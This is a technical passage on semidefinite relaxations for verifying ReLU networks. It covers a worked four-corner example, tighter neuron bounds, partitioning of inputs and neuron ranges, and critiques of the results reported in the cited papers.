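Since h₁ + ReLU(h₂ − h₁) is the larger of h₁ and h₂, the second and third layers together compute the largest of the four h values. That value is |x₁| + |x₂|, so the network outputs −|x₁| − |x₂|. Its minimum over the input square is −2, reached at all four corners.

The safety rule is y ≥ −2.1. The solver SCS returned about −2.0002 for the doubly non-negative relaxation, above this limit. Brown and colleagues then factored the lifted matrix with an alternating least-squares method that keeps all entries non-negative. They found four factors and reported a maximum entrywise error of about 0.00012.

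Dividing each factor's input by its weight gives a corner of the square to within 0.0002. A forward pass from each corner confirms the value −2:

| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | r₁, r₂ | Output | Printed weight ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2.1, 2, 2.1, 0 | 4.1, 0 | −2 | 0.4918 |
| (−1, 1) | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 2.1, 0, 4.1, 0 | 2.1, 2 | −2 | 0.5045 |
| (−1, −1) | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2.1, 0, 2.1, 2 | 2.1, 2 | −2 | 0.5228 |
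| (1, 1) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 4.1, 0, 2.1, 0 | 4.1, 0 | −2 | 0.4116 |

The relaxation is therefore exact up to solver error. An approximate factorisation alone would not prove this, but the forward passes give a valid upper bound on OPT however inaccurate the factors are. Two of the scaled inputs lie slightly outside the square, so one should move them to the nearest permitted point before running the network.

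The average input is a poor guide to the gap here too. The weighted average of the four printed inputs is about (−0.12, −0.09), where the output is only −0.21. That output alone would allow a gap as large as 1.79, but the true gap is zero.

The printed weights contain a discrepancy. Their squares should sum to 1, the corner entry of the lifted matrix, but they sum to about 0.94:

```
0.2419 + 0.2545 + 0.2734 + 0.1694 = 0.9392
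```

The shortfall is about 500 times the reported entrywise error. These four factors would also give an objective of about −1.88 instead of the reported −2.0002. A missing fifth factor or a misprint could explain both differences, but Brown and colleagues describe the factorisation as having rank four. The bound's exactness isn't in doubt, because the forward passes require only the corners.

### Tighter bounds on the neurons

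If the bound is loose and the relaxation already has the constraints it needs, the next thing to try is usually tighter neuron bounds. Suppose a pre-activation value lies in [−1, 0.1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 0.5]. If its mean is 0, the triangle relaxation allows a mean output of up to 0.33 with the interval arithmetic bounds, compared with 0.091 with the true bounds.

The gains can be substantial in deep networks, as in the earlier comparison of interval and symbolic bounds on the 9×100 network. Bound propagation takes little computation compared with solving a semidefinite program. Optimising each bound separately takes much more, since it requires solving two optimisation problems per neuron. With the doubly non-negative relaxation and a box of inputs, this effort should go into the second and later layers, because the relaxation already implies the triangle in the first layer.

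### Partitioning the input set

A verifier can also divide the input set into parts, solve the relaxation on each part and keep the worst bound. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves that this never worsens the canonical bound for a network with one hidden layer. The relaxation confines an input from [l, u] to a ball whose diameter runs from lξ to uξ, and the ball for any subinterval lies inside this one. The same reasoning covers deeper networks if the neuron bounds on each part are at least as tight as those for the whole set.

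The ball limits an input's variance across the factors to (u − l)²/4. Anderson and colleagues call the sum of these variances the rank-1 gap and choose partitions that reduce its upper limit. Cutting one input's interval into k equal parts reduces that input's term in the limit by a factor of k², which is the best that k parts can do. But a large rank-1 gap doesn't always mean a large relaxation gap. In the four-corner network, the rank-1 gap is close to 2, the maximum for the square, although the bound is exact.

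To decide which input to cut in half, they derive a worst-case error limit proportional to the largest absolute value among all the input bounds. They therefore cut the input with the bound farthest from zero. There are several reasons to doubt this rule:

- The limit falls on only one of the two halves, while the final bound is the worse of the two.
- The rule ignores width, so it would cut [10, 10.1] before [−1, 2].
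- Their theorem excludes an input whose interval is symmetric about zero, such as [−1, 1].

Their rule for the triangle relaxation follows the error more closely. It picks the neuron with the largest product of output weight and triangle height, where the height is −ul/(u − l), and splits the input set along the plane where that neuron switches on. Choosing the best set of several neurons is NP-hard.

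They tested this rule on an Iris classifier with one hidden layer and ten nominal inputs, each perturbed by up to 0.1. Without partitioning, the triangle relaxation failed to certify the network. Cutting along the chosen neuron certified all ten inputs and raised the average solving time from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds. Cutting along the worst neuron left the bound unchanged.

Partitioning had no noticeable effect on the semidefinite relaxation for this classifier or for a random 5 × 5 network. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the bounds already being nearly exact, and they report a substantial improvement on larger networks. A later version of this work, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025), presents partitioning as a branch-and-bound approach.

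On the ring, one cut doesn't improve the canonical bound. The bound depends only on the distances between the input vectors, so rotating them until x₁ equals ξ doesn't change its value. The vector equation x₁ = ξ corresponds to the ordinary input x₁ = 1, which is in the upper half of the interval, so the bound there is still 9.51. By symmetry, the lower half gives the same value.

The rotation does, however, create a negative entry: the lifted form of (1 − x₃)(1 − x₄) is now about −0.43. The condition Λ ≥ 0, which had no effect before the cut, therefore becomes useful. Since the maximum lies at a corner and reversing all the signs changes nothing, it is enough to treat x₁ = 1. Three non-negative entries, the lifted forms of

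```
(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃),     (1 − x₃)(1 − x₄),     (1 + x₄)(1 + x₅),
```

then limit the sum of the five mean squared differences to 16. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bound is at most √80 ≈ 8.94.

| Method for the ring | Upper bound (exact value 8) |
|---|---|
| Canonical or doubly non-negative, no cut | 9.51 |
| Canonical, x₁ cut at 0 | 9.51 |
| Doubly non-negative, x₁ = 1 | at most 8.94 |
| Canonical, all five inputs cut at 0 | 8.41 |

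The last row replaces neurons that are always active or inactive with linear functions. In the worst of its 32 parts, the inputs alternate in sign except for one neighbouring pair. The other four pairs become linear, and the remaining pair accounts for the whole error of √2 − 1.

Cutting the range of each of n inputs in half produces 2ⁿ problems. Five inputs give 32, but a 784-pixel image would give 2⁷⁸⁴, so a practical verifier must either cut only a few inputs or choose its cuts adaptively.

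### Splitting the range of a neuron

The range to split need not belong to an input. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* takes a neuron, or any linear combination w = φᵀλ of neurons, and divides its range at points γ₀ < γ₁ < … < γ_K. In a true state, w lies in one of these pieces, where (w − γₘ₋₁)(γₘ − w) ≥ 0. The lifted form is

```
φᵀΛφ ≤ (γₘ₋₁ + γₘ)φᵀλ − γₘ₋₁γₘ
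```

This is the usual bound constraint on a narrower interval. Splitting the original interval into K equal pieces reduces the largest variance the constraint allows by a factor of K².

Instead of solving a separate semidefinite program for every piece, the method looks for linear inequalities that hold in all of them:

1. Solve the canonical relaxation.
2. Find the directions φ in which the solution has positive variance, from the eigenvectors of Λ − λλᵀ.
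3. Solve two further semidefinite programs per direction to obtain the range of w.
4. Use a linear program to search for an inequality that is valid on every piece but excludes the current solution.
5. Add the inequalities found and solve the relaxation again.

The second step of the printed algorithm has a sign error. It uses the positive eigenvalues of λλᵀ − Λ, but this matrix has none because the lifted matrix is positive semidefinite. As printed, the algorithm would therefore never add a cut.

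The experiments used Iris classifiers and at most ten rounds of cuts. The perturbation limit was 0.15 for the networks with five or ten hidden layers and 0.075 for the others.

| Hidden layers | Dividing points | Certified by canonical relaxation | Certified with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 15 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

These improvements are large, but each percentage is probably based on only five cases, since the percentages are all multiples of 20 and the plots show five inputs per network. The last two rows also seem to come from different networks, because the average trace gap before any cuts is 491.71 in one and 513.71 in the other. The additional dividing points may therefore not be the only reason for the increase from 60% to 100%.

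With ten hidden layers, each input took 143 to 166 seconds, including 85 to 100 seconds for the linear programs. The method takes exponential time in the worst case, and the proof that its gap shrinks to zero requires unlimited rounds and infinitely many dividing points. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio's *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* also derives linear constraints from eigenvectors, combines them with branch-and-bound, and proves that the combination can close the gap.

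A cut at a neuron's switching point is especially useful because the neuron is linear on each side. In the example that applies ReLU repeatedly before subtracting x/2, cutting the input at 0 fixes the state of every neuron in each half. If the verifier then replaces each neuron with its linear function, solving two small problems lowers the bound from as much as 0.75 to the exact 1/2 at every depth. In a network with k unstable neurons that switch at different places, the same strategy may need up to 2ᵏ cases.

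### Moving up the hierarchy

Higher levels of Parrilo's hierarchy reduce the error of the cone without splitting the problem. They are worth considering when the doubly non-negative solution satisfies every equation and has no negative entries but the bound is still loose, as with the ring. But even for the four-corner network, whose lifted matrix has 31 rows, level 1 would multiply the number of unknowns by 11.

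Brown and colleagues do not measure how much these levels improve verification bounds. The small random networks used so far would be a poor test, since the doubly non-negative relaxation is already exact on nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is exact as often on larger, trained networks, where level 1 would take far more computation.
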